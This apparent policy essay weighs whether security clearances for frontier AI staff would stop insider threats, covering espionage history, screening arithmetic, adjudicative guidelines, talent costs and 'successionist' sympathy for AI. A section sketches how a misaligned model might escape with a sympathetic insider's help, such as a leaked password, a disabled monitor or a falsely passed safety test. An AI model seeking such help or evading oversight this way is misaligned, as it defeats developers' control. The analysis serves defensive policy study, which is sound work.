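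Both leakers had technical jobs that let them see far more than their work required. Snowden had been a systems administrator, and Teixeira maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit. An infrastructure engineer at an AI company is in a similar position. Neither leaker was a planted agent, and Teixeira was mostly trying to impress his friends online. His record did contain a warning, a 2018 suspension from high school after a classmate heard him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails. But violent talk by a teenager does little to predict whether he will post secret documents on a gaming platform.

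Background checks also failed in the atomic bomb program, where the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall each passed Los Alamos secrets to the Soviet Union out of political conviction.

Famous insider cases are a biased sample because they are all failures. Successes, such as an agency rejecting an applicant over a hidden foreign contact, don't become famous. The famous cases show that a clearance can't be the only protection, but they don't show how often clearances fail.

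### The Pentagon's studies of American spies

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office, has tried to be more systematic. The government created it in 1986 because of John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who sold codes to the Soviet Union for almost two decades. His arrest was one of 11 for espionage in 1985, according to *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017). Walker had served for about 12 years before he first approached the Soviets, so he too began spying after the Navy had decided to trust him.

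*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) used a PERSEREC database, based largely on public sources, to study 173 Americans who began spying between 1947 and 2007. Of those who started after 1990, 37 percent had no clearance that gave them access to classified information. Most of the rest had passed an investigation. Two-thirds of the post-1990 group volunteered rather than being recruited. That pattern fits people who decided to spy after they were hired better than it fits agents whom a foreign service had sent to apply.

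Motives had shifted too. Eighty percent of the post-1990 group received no payment, and Herbig found no sign that anyone who began after 2000 was paid. Some had failed to collect, so this doesn't prove that they had no interest in money. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive, and more of the spies were naturalized citizens or had close ties abroad. Secrecy News' *The Changing Face*, which summarizes the study, notes that 65 percent were still native born.

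Those figures give some support to asking about foreign ties. Naturalized citizens were roughly 6 percent of US citizens in 2007, so if they made up the other 35 percent of spies, their rate of known espionage was about eight times that of the native born. Part of the difference may come from investigators watching them more closely, or from agencies hiring them for work that involves their country of origin. The database averages fewer than three new spies a year, in a country where several million people held clearances for much of the period. That is a risk of around one in a million a year, and eight times that is still very small. An official who rejected everyone with relatives abroad would turn away a huge number of loyal people for each spy.

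AI companies may face higher odds of an insider case, since they have far fewer employees than the government has clearance holders and have produced several public cases in three years. But the two rates aren't comparable, because Ding's crime was trade secret theft, Li has not been convicted of anything, and the 2008 database did not try to count people who took files to a new employer. Herbig's 2017 report added leaks, economic espionage and export violations, partly because espionage no longer always resembled Walker's.

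### Why rare traits are hard to screen for

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates how well polygraph screening can find spies when they are rare. The Energy Department requested the study after Congress expanded polygraph screening at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The same arithmetic applies to any screening method that makes mistakes, including interviews and record checks.

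The Council imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, taking a test more accurate than it thought polygraph screening was likely to be. If the passing score were set to catch 80 percent of the spies, eight spies would fail, but so would about 16 percent of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 1,598 people.

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent employees | 1,598 | 8,392 | 9,990 |
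| Total | 1,606 | 8,394 | 10,000 |

Therefore, only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, and about 200 innocent people fail for each spy caught. The test still has some value, because an employee's chance of being a spy is 1 in 1,000 before the test, about 1 in 201 after failing it, and 1 in 4,197 after passing it. But the two spies who passed are still at work, now with a passed test on file, as Ames had.

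The employer could make the test easier to pass. In the Council's second example, only 39 innocent people fail, which an agency could tolerate, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs. A real clearance process that rejects a small share of applicants must be close to this second setting, unless its investigators are much more accurate than the imagined test.

Screening works better when spies are more common. If 100 of the 10,000 employees were spies, the first test would catch 80 of them and wrongly fail 1,584 innocent people, so about one failure in 21 would be a real spy. People who think foreign services have placed many recruits in AI companies should therefore expect more from screening than people who think such recruits are very rare, though neither group has much data. Screening fewer people also helps. If a company screened only the 20 people who may copy the weights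 under RAND's SL3 limit, the same test would wrongly fail about three of them, few enough for a security team to investigate properly.

Defenders of clearances can fairly object that nobody decides a case on one test, and that a bad result usually leads to more questions before anyone loses a job. Suppose everyone who failed the first test took a second, equally accurate test with independent errors. About six of the eight spies would fail again, along with 256 innocent people, so the chance that someone who failed twice was a spy would rise to about 1 in 41. That is an improvement, but still a poor basis for firing someone. In practice the errors would overlap, because an anxious person may fail both tests and a well-trained spy may pass both.

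The Council concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening." It was more positive about tests on a specific incident, where the examiner can ask about a known event. This is a reason to investigate particular suspicious acts, such as a large download, rather than ask all staff whether they might one day betray the company. The Council also warned that overconfidence in the polygraph is dangerous because managers may relax other precautions around people who have passed.

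### The defense of clearances

Much of what a clearance investigation checks is more common than espionage and easier to confirm. Investigators can verify a debt or an undisclosed foreign bank account from records, with far fewer errors than a test for deceit. An employer may reasonably keep someone with large gambling debts away from model weights without believing they are a spy. Ames's money troubles show why debt could matter. But checking for debt would have identified few of the recent spies in PERSEREC's data who took no money, and debt may be an even weaker signal among AI engineers with valuable stock. Foreign ties are more relevant, but they are very common in this workforce, so an adjudicator would have to distinguish relatives whom a foreign government could threaten from those who merely live abroad.

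The duty to report foreign contacts and colleagues' worrying behavior can work even when the original investigation found nothing. In 1996 a colleague told a security officer that Montes might be under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her and could prove nothing, but he remembered her four years later when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. The Pentagon study that RAND cites also suggests that colleagues often notice something worrying.

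People do not always report warning signs, even when they have a duty to. The Air Force's inspector general found in 2023 that Teixeira's supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence and looking up material unrelated to his job. Some members of his unit deliberately withheld what they knew because they thought security officials would overreact. A company can write the same duty to report into its employment contracts, but a clearance holder who lies to a government investigator also commits a federal crime. Someone in Alfozan's alleged position would have had to report the royal contact or risk prosecution for hiding it, though neither the duty nor the threat of prosecution would necessarily have stopped someone from putting a microphone behind a television.

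Continuous vetting addresses the largest weakness in the historical record, which is that most of the well-known insiders turned after they were cleared. An automated check can find an arrest or a suspicious bank transaction within days instead of years, and it would have had a good chance of flagging Ames's cash. But the Pentagon had enrolled its whole cleared workforce by October 2021, and Teixeira began posting secrets a few months later. His posts left no trace in the financial, travel and criminal records the system searched. Investigators also have to follow up on alerts, and the backlog has been growing. There is good evidence that continuous vetting finds ordinary problems sooner, but much less evidence that it finds spies.

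Deterrence may be the largest benefit of clearances. A foreign agent may never apply for a job that requires a long investigation, and an employee who expects regular checks may decide that selling a file is too risky. The National Research Council accepted that even an inaccurate polygraph could deter some people or lead them to confess if they believed it worked.

The threat of prison probably deters people too, but it comes mostly from secrecy law, not from the background check. Teixeira got 15 years for sharing classified documents with people he knew online, while Ding got less than one year for stealing Google's trade secrets to build a business. If Congress required clearances for AI staff but left the models unclassified, someone who stole weights would still face charges like Ding's, with similar penalties unless Congress also raised them.

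Nobody knows how many people clearances deter, because someone who decides not to spy leaves no record. Agencies know how many applicants they reject, but not how many of those would have misused access if they had received it. Spies who escape detection are counted as loyal employees. To measure the effect properly, an agency would have to give secrets to a random group of people without vetting them and compare them with vetted staff, which no agency will do. Even then, the group would have to be very large to show a difference, because spying is so rare.

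Detection is easier to test than deterrence. Security teams already hire people to attack their networks and report which attacks succeeded. An agency or an AI company could test vetting the same way by sending in applicants with invented histories and counting how many the investigators caught. This would show how well the process catches planted candidates and false identities, but almost nothing about how it handles employees who are honest when hired and betray their employer three years later, as Ding did.

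## Would a clearance investigation detect sympathy for AI over humans?

Some writers worry about employees who would side with an AI system against the people trying to control it. A clearance investigation would probably miss such employees. Investigators look for signs of disloyalty to the United States, and a loyal American with no debts can still hold the view, called successionism, that AI ought to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence.

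### How a belief about AI could become a security problem

A misaligned model has goals that its developers did not intend. To escape, it would have to copy its weights to outside computers or stop the company from shutting it down. Many of the defenses against this depend on staff who want them to work. A sympathetic employee could give the model a password, switch off a monitor or sign off on a safety test that the model had failed. Two-person rules would help unless both people were sympathizers. A sympathizer could do all this without being approached by a foreign recruiter or being paid.

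In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026), who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes how someone might reach that point. He is mainly concerned about utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being that results. Many of them would count an AI's well-being equally with a person's. A utilitarian engineer might expect AIs to make better decisions than humans and to enjoy far more well-being than humans ever could. If voters then decided to limit the power of AI and keep people in charge, the engineer might think they had made a terrible mistake and release a model that could overrule them. Hendrycks wants the public to see utilitarian influence in the industry as a "severe insider threat," though he allows that possibly none of the people he names endorse human extinction.

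A successionist also has a reason to keep a misaligned model contained. The model's goals could be arbitrary, and it might not be conscious or capable of happiness. Anyone who wants flourishing AIs to inherit the future should therefore want researchers to solve alignment first. The dangerous employee is one who is convinced that a particular model already has good values and who trusts that judgment over the company's tests. This employee need not be a successionist, and might think the model would govern humans well or that the company treats it cruelly.

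### Who holds successionist views?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has openly argued for succession. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable for four reasons: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to think positively about this but wanted any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people."

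In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton recommended meeting AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure." He said more bluntly in July 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession," according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). The article adds that Google cofounder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist."

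Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor," an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people should be glad to let it decide the future. He describes his podcast series on the subject as being about "posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity." An arbitrary misaligned model would not qualify as worthy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Faggella as an example of successionists who explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people but remain open to a digital species replacing humanity as we know it.

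Nobody has good figures for how common such views are among AI staff. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 5 percent of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10 percent accept it because AI will be morally superior. These estimates are one researcher's impressions. The large surveys described in AI Impacts' *FAQ* asked thousands of AI researchers how likely human extinction or a similar outcome was. The median answer in 2023 was 5 percent on most versions of the question. The survey gave extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so it measured how likely researchers thought extinction was, not whether they would object to it.

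People can expect an outcome without wanting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who thinks superintelligence will leave humanity permanently under AI rule. He called this "not my preferred outcome," though better than everyone dying.

### From belief to action

A person can hold a successionist view without welcoming the outcome, welcome it without being willing to break rules for it, and be willing to break rules without doing so. A philosopher might conclude that a universe of happier minds would be better than ours and still hope that humanity survives, just as people can accept an argument for giving away most of their income without doing it. Sutton goes further and welcomes succession, but says people should not have it forced on them. An engineer who promised to help a model bypass its safeguards would be willing to break rules. Nobody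 has publicly documented a successionist at an AI company breaking rules to bring about succession.

In 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released a review of the research behind the clearance guidelines. For the guidelines on conflicts of national loyalty, ODNI (2016) uses the theory of planned behavior, a standard psychological model in which people's intentions shape what they do. Those intentions depend on their attitudes, the opinions of those around them, and whether they think they could succeed. A successionist essay is evidence of an attitude, which is two steps away from behavior. The same attitude would be more worrying in a team that shared it, or in a job where one person could move an AI model's weights alone.

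### What the adjudicative guidelines cover

Adjudicators decide clearance cases under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which took effect in June 2017 and requires applicants to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States." As contractors, AI company staff would be subject to the same text, because the Department of Defense has added it to the directive that governs contractors' cases, *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992).

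Guideline A, which covers allegiance, states that "there is no positive test for allegiance" and directs adjudicators to negative signs, such as supporting hostile acts or putting another country's interests ahead of America's. The second sign doesn't cover favoring an AI's interests, because an AI is not a country. The disqualifying conditions include taking part in or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States, and "association or sympathy" with people who commit them.

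A further condition covers sympathy with "persons or organizations" that use force, or "any other illegal or unconstitutional means," to overthrow or influence the government, obstruct officials or deny others their rights. This clause comes closest to the worry about AI. If engineers plotted to release a model so that it could take over the government, sympathy with the engineers would count, but sympathy with the model probably would not, because the ordinary legal meaning of "persons or organizations" does not include software. Henderson (2019), a former clearance investigator, interprets Guideline A as concerning unlawful speech and action, so an essay in favor of AI succession would fall outside it.

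Guidelines B and C cover foreign influence and preference for a foreign country. An American's loyalty to a model built in San Francisco gives an adjudicator no foreign tie to weigh. Loyalty to a Chinese company's model might count under Guideline B, but only because the company is Chinese.

Guideline E, on personal conduct, is broader. Most of it concerns dishonesty and rule-breaking, but it also covers "credible adverse information that is not explicitly covered under any other guideline." That information must support a judgment that the person is untrustworthy, unwilling to follow rules or otherwise likely to mishandle secrets. Guideline L covers outside work that conflicts with someone's security duties. It extends to unpaid work for a US organization that publishes on protected technology, so an employee might have to declare writing for a successionist think tank if officials counted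 AI as such a technology. Officials would be concerned that the writer might disclose secrets, whatever the think tank's philosophy.

### What the questionnaire asks about associations

Section 29 of the SF-86, the "association record," has seven yes-or-no questions, which cover three subjects:

- Terrorism: belonging to a group dedicated to it, taking part, advocating it, or associating with anyone involved in furthering it.
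- Overthrowing the US government by force: belonging to a group dedicated to it, taking part, or advocating it.
- Using force or violence to discourage people from exercising their rights: belonging to a group that advocates or practices this, "with the specific intent to further such action," in the wording that ClearanceJobs (2020) quotes.

Every question is about force, violence or terrorism, and the other sections on loyalty cover foreign countries and people. No question is about loyalty to humanity or willingness to keep an AI system under control.

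A successionist therefore has no need to lie. OPM, the federal personnel agency that publishes the SF-86, warns applicants that they could be prosecuted for withholding or falsifying information, but this threat has no effect on someone who is never asked about successionist views. The Personnel Vetting Questionnaire now replacing the SF-86 is based on the same thirteen guidelines, so switching forms does not solve the problem.

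### A successionist with a clean record

Suppose Ellen is a US citizen with no debts, arrests, drug use or foreign relatives. She has published several essays arguing that AI should replace humanity over the next few centuries, peacefully and with people's consent. A frontier AI company wants her for a classified project and sponsors her for a Top Secret clearance.

The company might reject Ellen before the government investigated her. Hendrycks reports that Michael Druggan, an engineer at xAI, announced he was leaving shortly after posting views of this kind, and attributed his departure to his posts about "AI philosophy." Another company might not mind Ellen's essays or might never read them.

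Ellen truthfully answers no to every question about associations on the questionnaire. If she had given a talk on succession at a conference in Toronto, she would have to list the trip and the conference because they took place abroad, but not what she said there. The checks of police, credit and terrorism records find nothing.

Investigators ask references, supervisors and neighbors about Ellen's honesty, reliability and loyalty to the United States, and a colleague might mention her essays in reply. Under a 2016 policy, investigators may also search her public social media, but only for material relevant to the guidelines, and they may not ask for her passwords. If her interviewer brings up the essays, she can repeat what she has published. Some agencies would also polygraph her about espionage, sabotage and secret foreign contacts, all of which she could honestly deny.

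An adjudicator who wanted to reject Ellen would need a ground. Guideline A doesn't fit because she advocates no force or illegality, and Guidelines B and C don't fit because she has no foreign ties. That leaves the catch-all in Guideline E, under which the adjudicator would have to argue that someone who would accept the end of humanity cannot be trusted to protect it, or that her views make her unwilling to follow rules. A denial is possible because SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favor of national security. But Ellen would probably get her clearance in the end, since she could respond to a denial by asking for a hearing, where the government would have to explain why lawful essays calling for consent suggest that she would mishandle secrets.

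The existing rules would put her clearance at greater risk if she had written under a pseudonym and investigators found out. Guideline E covers conduct that could be used to blackmail someone because it would damage their standing if revealed. A foreign intelligence service that identified her could threaten to tell her employer, which had already parted with one successionist.

### A candidate who has offered to help a model

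Paul has the same clean record as Ellen but has published nothing. He has told two colleagues over lunch that he would help a model escape if he believed it was conscious and the company tried to shut it down.

No question on the form would elicit Paul's remark, and no database contains it. The government would learn of it only from the two colleagues, and Paul is unlikely to list them as references. Investigators on a Top Secret case also interview people the applicant did not name, but only a few, and the colleagues may have thought he was joking. If they hold clearances, they have a duty to report the remark, but they might keep quiet, as some members of Jack Teixeira's unit did.

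If the remark did reach an adjudicator, Guideline E would provide much stronger grounds against Paul than against Ellen, because he has said he would break the rules. Guideline E also covers breaking a written commitment to an employer, but Paul has not done that yet. Guideline A's reference to sabotage might also apply if the model belonged to the government. It fits a commercial model poorly, because the sabotage would be against a company rather than "against the United States."

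Paul could reply that he was discussing a thought experiment. SEAD 4 lets adjudicators discount unsubstantiated information and tells them to consider how serious, frequent and recent the conduct was and what motivated it. A single remark that one person half remembers might not be enough. If both colleagues described a specific and repeated offer, he would probably lose.

The company could have learned all this by asking the same two people, and could have taken Paul off the project that afternoon. Government investigators would ask formally, and lying to them is a crime, so they might get an answer that a friendly manager would not.

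### Adding AI to the criteria

No agency or bill appears to have proposed asking clearance applicants about their views on AI. Hendrycks comes closest, suggesting that the government could block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies once AI can do more of its own research and progress therefore depends less on talented individuals. He does not mention clearances or describe how officials would identify utilitarians.

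Officials could write a narrow rule about conduct. The form might ask whether applicants have ever helped an AI system evade the people responsible for it, or offered or planned to do so. An adjudicator would then have an explicit ground for rejecting Paul, whoever owned the model. A false answer would be a crime, and cleared colleagues would know to report a remark like his. Ellen could answer no and keep writing her essays. The rule would exclude few honest applicants, but anyone seriously planning to free a model would also be ready to lie on a form.

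A broader rule would exclude any applicant who believes that AI should replace humanity, including Ellen. There is a reasonable case for this in a small number of jobs. A company choosing the 20 people who may copy its weights can prefer someone else to a successionist without proving that the successionist would misuse the access. If Critch's guesses are right, and the two groups he describes don't overlap, the company would lose about 15 percent of its candidates but avoid giving the weights to people who lack one strong reason to resist a model's request for help. The case is much weaker for a government rule covering everyone near a frontier model, and such a rule would also face the constitutional limits on punishing people for beliefs and associations.

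Applicants can also tell which answer investigators want to a question about beliefs. Hendrycks thinks that people who regard AI as humanity's fitter successor already keep quiet at work, because companies may cut ties with those who speak up. An official question would give them another reason to keep quiet. Ellen, who is honest, would say yes and lose her job, while a less honest person with the same opinions would say no and keep theirs. The company can now read Ellen's essays and decide where she should work, but it would lose that information if people like her stopped publishing.

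### How belief tests performed during the early Cold War

The US government has screened for beliefs before. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees and set up boards to judge doubtful cases. The boards could count "sympathetic association" with any group on the attorney general's list of subversive organizations as evidence of disloyalty. President Eisenhower replaced the program in 1953 with Executive Order 10450, which SEAD 4 still lists among its legal authorities.

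Truman's loyalty program checked several million people and dismissed a few hundred. In 1950 the chairman of its review board told a Senate subcommittee that the FBI had not found evidence of espionage in a single case. The boards could not observe beliefs directly, so they asked about things they thought went with them, such as books, friends and opinions on race. Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the US Employment Service, lost her job on the word of informants whose names even the board did not know. One examiner asked her whether she had written to the Red Cross to object to the segregation of donated blood.

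The boards also cleared people they should have rejected. In 1949 the review board cleared William Remington, a Commerce Department economist whom a former Soviet courier had accused of giving her secret information. A jury later convicted him of perjury for denying that he had done so.

The University of California used an oath instead of an investigation. In 1950 it dismissed 31 professors who refused to swear that they were not Communists. It did not accuse any of them of being Communists, and most objected to the oath on principle. A Communist who was willing to lie could have signed it and kept teaching.

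These programs are a fair test of belief screening because the threat was real and Communist belief did predict it. Soviet cables deciphered by American codebreakers show that many Americans spied for Moscow in the 1940s, and most of those spies were Communists or close to the party. The low yield may mean that few active spies were left to find, since Soviet intelligence had broken off contact with many of its American sources by 1947. But the boards could look for ties to a party that had members, meetings and newspapers and was backed by a foreign state. A screen for successionists would have less to look for, because someone can agree with all the successionist essays and podcasts without joining anything.

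### Whom a belief question would catch

Officials would have trouble even defining the belief. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term hides a larger group who want our biological species to be replaced by posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. Many in this group reject succession by AI and could truthfully deny supporting it. Sutton's version includes both AI and augmented humans as successors.

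Public statements can be just as hard to classify. In October 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026), many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species. He could also have meant that humanity should be proud of what it creates. An adjudicator would have to decide which he meant from a one-sentence post.

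A person's associations also would not settle whether they sympathize with AI over humans. Vox reported on an invitation-only symposium about building AI as a "worthy successor" to humanity. One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, opposed the idea and told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. An investigator working from the guest list would have flagged him along with the idea's supporters.

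People who think AI systems might deserve moral concern are the largest group at risk of mistaken rejection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of AI experts, found that 57 percent agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about, while 21 percent disagreed. If 1,000 staff answered the same way, 570 would agree, nearly four times the roughly 150 who, on Critch's figures, would accept human extinction. Most of the 570 presumably want humans to stay in charge and AIs to be well treated.

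The two views also share arguments. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Someone who only wanted humane rules for testing models might well agree. Anthropic has employed researchers to study the welfare of its models since 2024, so a loosely worded clearance question could disqualify people for doing their jobs.

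### Attachments formed on the job

Most of the well-known insiders turned only after joining, and work on frontier AI may itself push people toward successionism. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build a technology they think might kill everyone feel a painful tension and look for ways to relieve it. Many tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good side to build it first. A few conclude that humanity's replacement would not be so bad. The essay offers this as an explanation of how such ideas spread, but does not measure how often it happens.

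Employees can also become attached to a particular model. Blake Lemoine had worked at Google for about seven years when he began testing LaMDA, one of its chatbots, for offensive speech in 2021. He came to believe that it was conscious. By his own account he put it in touch with a lawyer, and he gave documents about it to a US senator's office. Google suspended him in June 2022, after he took his concerns outside the company, and fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. He broke those rules on behalf of a model far less capable and persuasive than those of 2026, though he did not try to help it escape and said publicly what he was doing.

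A clearance investigation when Google hired Lemoine could not have found his attachment to LaMDA, because the system did not exist yet. Continuous vetting would probably have missed it too, because talking to LaMDA was part of his job and did not appear in the records that such vetting searches. His managers knew about the attachment months before the public did because he told them.

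## How much talent would a clearance requirement cost?

Most people forced out of frontier AI work by a clearance requirement would lose access because they are not US citizens, regardless of what a background investigation might have found. The number of non-citizens excluded would depend on how many jobs lawmakers choose to cover and how many non-citizens hold those jobs, which the companies do not publish.

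### Who does frontier AI work?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. That figure includes naturalized citizens and could include Americans who studied abroad. Elon Musk, for example, was born in South Africa, but the citizenship rule for clearances does not exclude him because he became a US citizen in 2002.

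The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, is a newer count that sorts researchers by where they went to college. It continues a tracker that the think tank MacroPolo ran until closing in 2025, and covers more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in AI. Fifty-seven percent took their first degrees in China, up 11 percentage points since 2022, and 13 percent took them in the United States. Between 2022 and 2025, the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent, while the share working in China rose from 27 to 41 percent.

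The same data suggest that roughly two-thirds of researchers who work in the United States went to college abroad. Carnegie reports that 89 percent of authors with American first degrees stay in the country to work. Those who stay make up about 12 percent of all authors, while 34 percent of all authors work in the United States. The two-thirds estimate is close to CSET's figure, although CSET also counted place of birth.

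College records are a poor guide to citizenship. A Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Stanford counts as American in Carnegie's data, while a Peking University graduate who became a US citizen ten years ago counts as Chinese. Conference authors also differ from the staff of frontier companies, since many are academics and the leading companies no longer publish their main advances.

Two other figures come closer to measuring citizenship. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan has estimated that half of the 300 top researchers are American, the Washington Post reported in October 2026. Her estimate leaves out the infrastructure engineers who may have the easiest access to model weights. *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) notes that non-citizens earn most of the doctorates that US universities award in AI-related fields. Some of those graduates later naturalize and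 others leave the country, so the share of non-citizens may be lower among experienced staff than among new graduates.

These figures make it plausible that between a third and a half of a frontier company's research staff are not U.S. citizens. An estimate of 70 percent would be too high, because it would count every foreign-born American as a noncitizen.

### Who could not get a clearance?

Only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance. The government can grant a non-citizen with rare expertise a limited access authorization, which covers specified information for a particular contract. The company has to show that no suitable citizen is readily available, and investigators must be able to check the person's last ten years. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, and it cannot cover anything the United States would refuse to share with the person's home country. If the government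 classified model weights as Top Secret, no non-citizen could work with them this way. Even at a lower level, the authorization would be almost useless for Chinese researchers, since a main purpose of the clearance requirement is to keep the weights from China.

Naturalizing eventually solves the problem, but permanent residents usually have to wait five years before they can apply for citizenship. Kraus points out that Indian and Chinese immigrants may first wait years for a green card because of per-country limits. A Chinese engineer who joined a US company this year could easily be ten years from a clearance.

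Dual nationals can hold clearances under the adjudicative guidelines, although hiding a second citizenship or acting in ways that favor the other country can disqualify them. Relatives abroad are a bigger obstacle. Adjudicators consider whether a foreign government could use a relative to pressure the applicant, and they give a lot of weight to which government it is. An American with parents in Toronto has little to explain, but one with parents in Shanghai may struggle to convince a judge that they would not give in to threats against their parents.

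Drug use is another obstacle. Federal law bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including marijuana, even though California allows it. For past use, adjudicators consider how recent and frequent it was and whether the person is likely to do it again. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the AI law think tank LawAI, warns that these standards may disqualify or discourage people in places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. Someone who would pass might still prefer not to describe past drug use to a federal investigator.

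Outright denials have been fairly rare. Reports to Congress in the 2010s mostly showed intelligence agencies rejecting fewer than one applicant in ten. But those applicants had chosen careers that needed a clearance, and people with obvious problems often don't apply. AI researchers have more relatives abroad than the usual applicants and never planned on government work, so their denial rate would probably be higher.

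### How long would the others wait?

LawAI says a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information usually takes six months to over a year. It was studying how to bring outside AI experts into government during a crisis, but employees of AI companies would go through the same clearance queue. Applicants with many foreign contacts can expect waits toward the longer end of these ranges, because investigators have more to check.

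An interim clearance lets some people start sooner. LawAI recommends using interim clearances more often, paying for more investigators, and having agencies accept one another's decisions. It also suggests considering fewer years of past drug use, or waiving the rules for experts who pose little risk. These changes could shorten the wait and clear some applicants who would otherwise be rejected, but the citizenship rule would still apply to everyone.

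A new law could let existing staff keep working while the government reviewed their applications. New hires would still have to wait for clearance, which would give companies a reason to recruit people who already have it. Those people work mostly at defense contractors and government agencies, and few of them have trained a frontier model.

### A company with 1,000 people near the weights

Suppose a company has 1,000 people whose work brings them close to the weights, none of them has a clearance, and 40 percent are not citizens, which is within the plausible range above. Suppose also that 10 percent of the citizens refuse to apply, the government denies 5 percent of those who apply, and each decision takes nine months. The refusal rate is a guess, and the denial rate may be too low for this workforce.

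The table compares a rule that covers all 1,000 with one that covers only 50 weight custodians, the number of people RAND would let work directly with the weights at SL3. It assumes the custodians have the same mix of nationalities as everyone else.

| | Rule covers 1,000 staff | Rule covers 50 custodians |
|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens who lose access | 400 | 20 |
| Citizens who refuse to apply | 60 | 3 |
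| Citizens the government denies | 27 | About 1 |
| Staff who get a clearance | 513 | About 26 |
| Work lost if applicants must stop while they wait | 405 person-years | About 20 person-years |

Under the broad rule, the company would lose nearly half of these staff, and more than four-fifths of those lost would be non-citizens. Doubling the denial rate to 10 percent would remove only 27 more people. The share of non-citizens matters much more. The company would keep 684 people if that share were 20 percent and 342 if it were 60 percent.

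The narrow rule leaves the company about 24 custodians short, but 570 of its other 950 staff are citizens. It would need to put forward about 28 of them to fill the gap, allowing for the same rates of refusal and denial. The 20 non-citizens who lose custody of the weights could move to other research at the company. The company could also avoid most of the 20 person-years by starting the applications early and letting the old custodians carry on until the new ones were cleared.

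The comparison slightly overstates the burden of the broad rule, because "near the weights" is a loose description and the company could reorganize so that fewer people needed access. It also slightly understates the burden of the narrow rule, because a few custodians may have skills that none of the 570 citizens has, and researchers who can't touch the weights may need a custodian's help with every unusual experiment. But the broad rule covers 20 times as many people, a difference much larger than these errors are likely to be. The narrow rule would mostly inconvenience a company, while the broad one could cripple its research for a year or more.

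The narrow rule also protects less, because it does nothing to stop researchers from revealing what they remember about how the next model works. Anyone who wants clearances mainly to protect research ideas therefore has to accept something closer to the first column.

### Would the excluded researchers leave the country?

Critics of excluding foreign staff expect many of the excluded workers to go to work for rivals. Just Security calls China the main alternative destination for these researchers. The Chinese government recruits through programs such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers with no ties to China. President Xi has set a national goal of gaining a competitive advantage in talent by 2035.

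The share of researchers educated in China who work there rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025, which Carnegie attributes to a booming Chinese job market and tighter American visa rules. The United States still gained 2,145 more researchers than it lost in the 2025 data, while China had a net loss of 1,729. For every researcher of American origin working in China, 30 of Chinese origin worked in the United States, down from 46 three years earlier. A clearance requirement would therefore put at risk an advantage that the United States still has but is already losing.

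The number of people who would actually leave is harder to estimate. Kraus cites a survey of international students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay in the United States. Eighteen percent said they would definitely not have come under a proposed four-year limit on student visas, and another 31 percent said they probably would not have. But people often threaten to leave and then stay. Some observers expected a large drop in foreign enrollment in 2025, and Kraus notes that early government data suggested a milder one. The weeks in June 2026 when Anthropic's foreign employees could not use its newest models were too few to show how many would leave.

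Immigration status would probably make a big difference to where workers went if the rule forced them out of their jobs. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses their job generally has 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. A permanent resident with a mortgage in San Francisco has no such deadline, and would more likely join an American company that the rule did not cover. Some would start their own companies. Kraus reports that 60 percent of the US companies on the 2025 Forbes list of promising AI startups had at least one immigrant cofounder.

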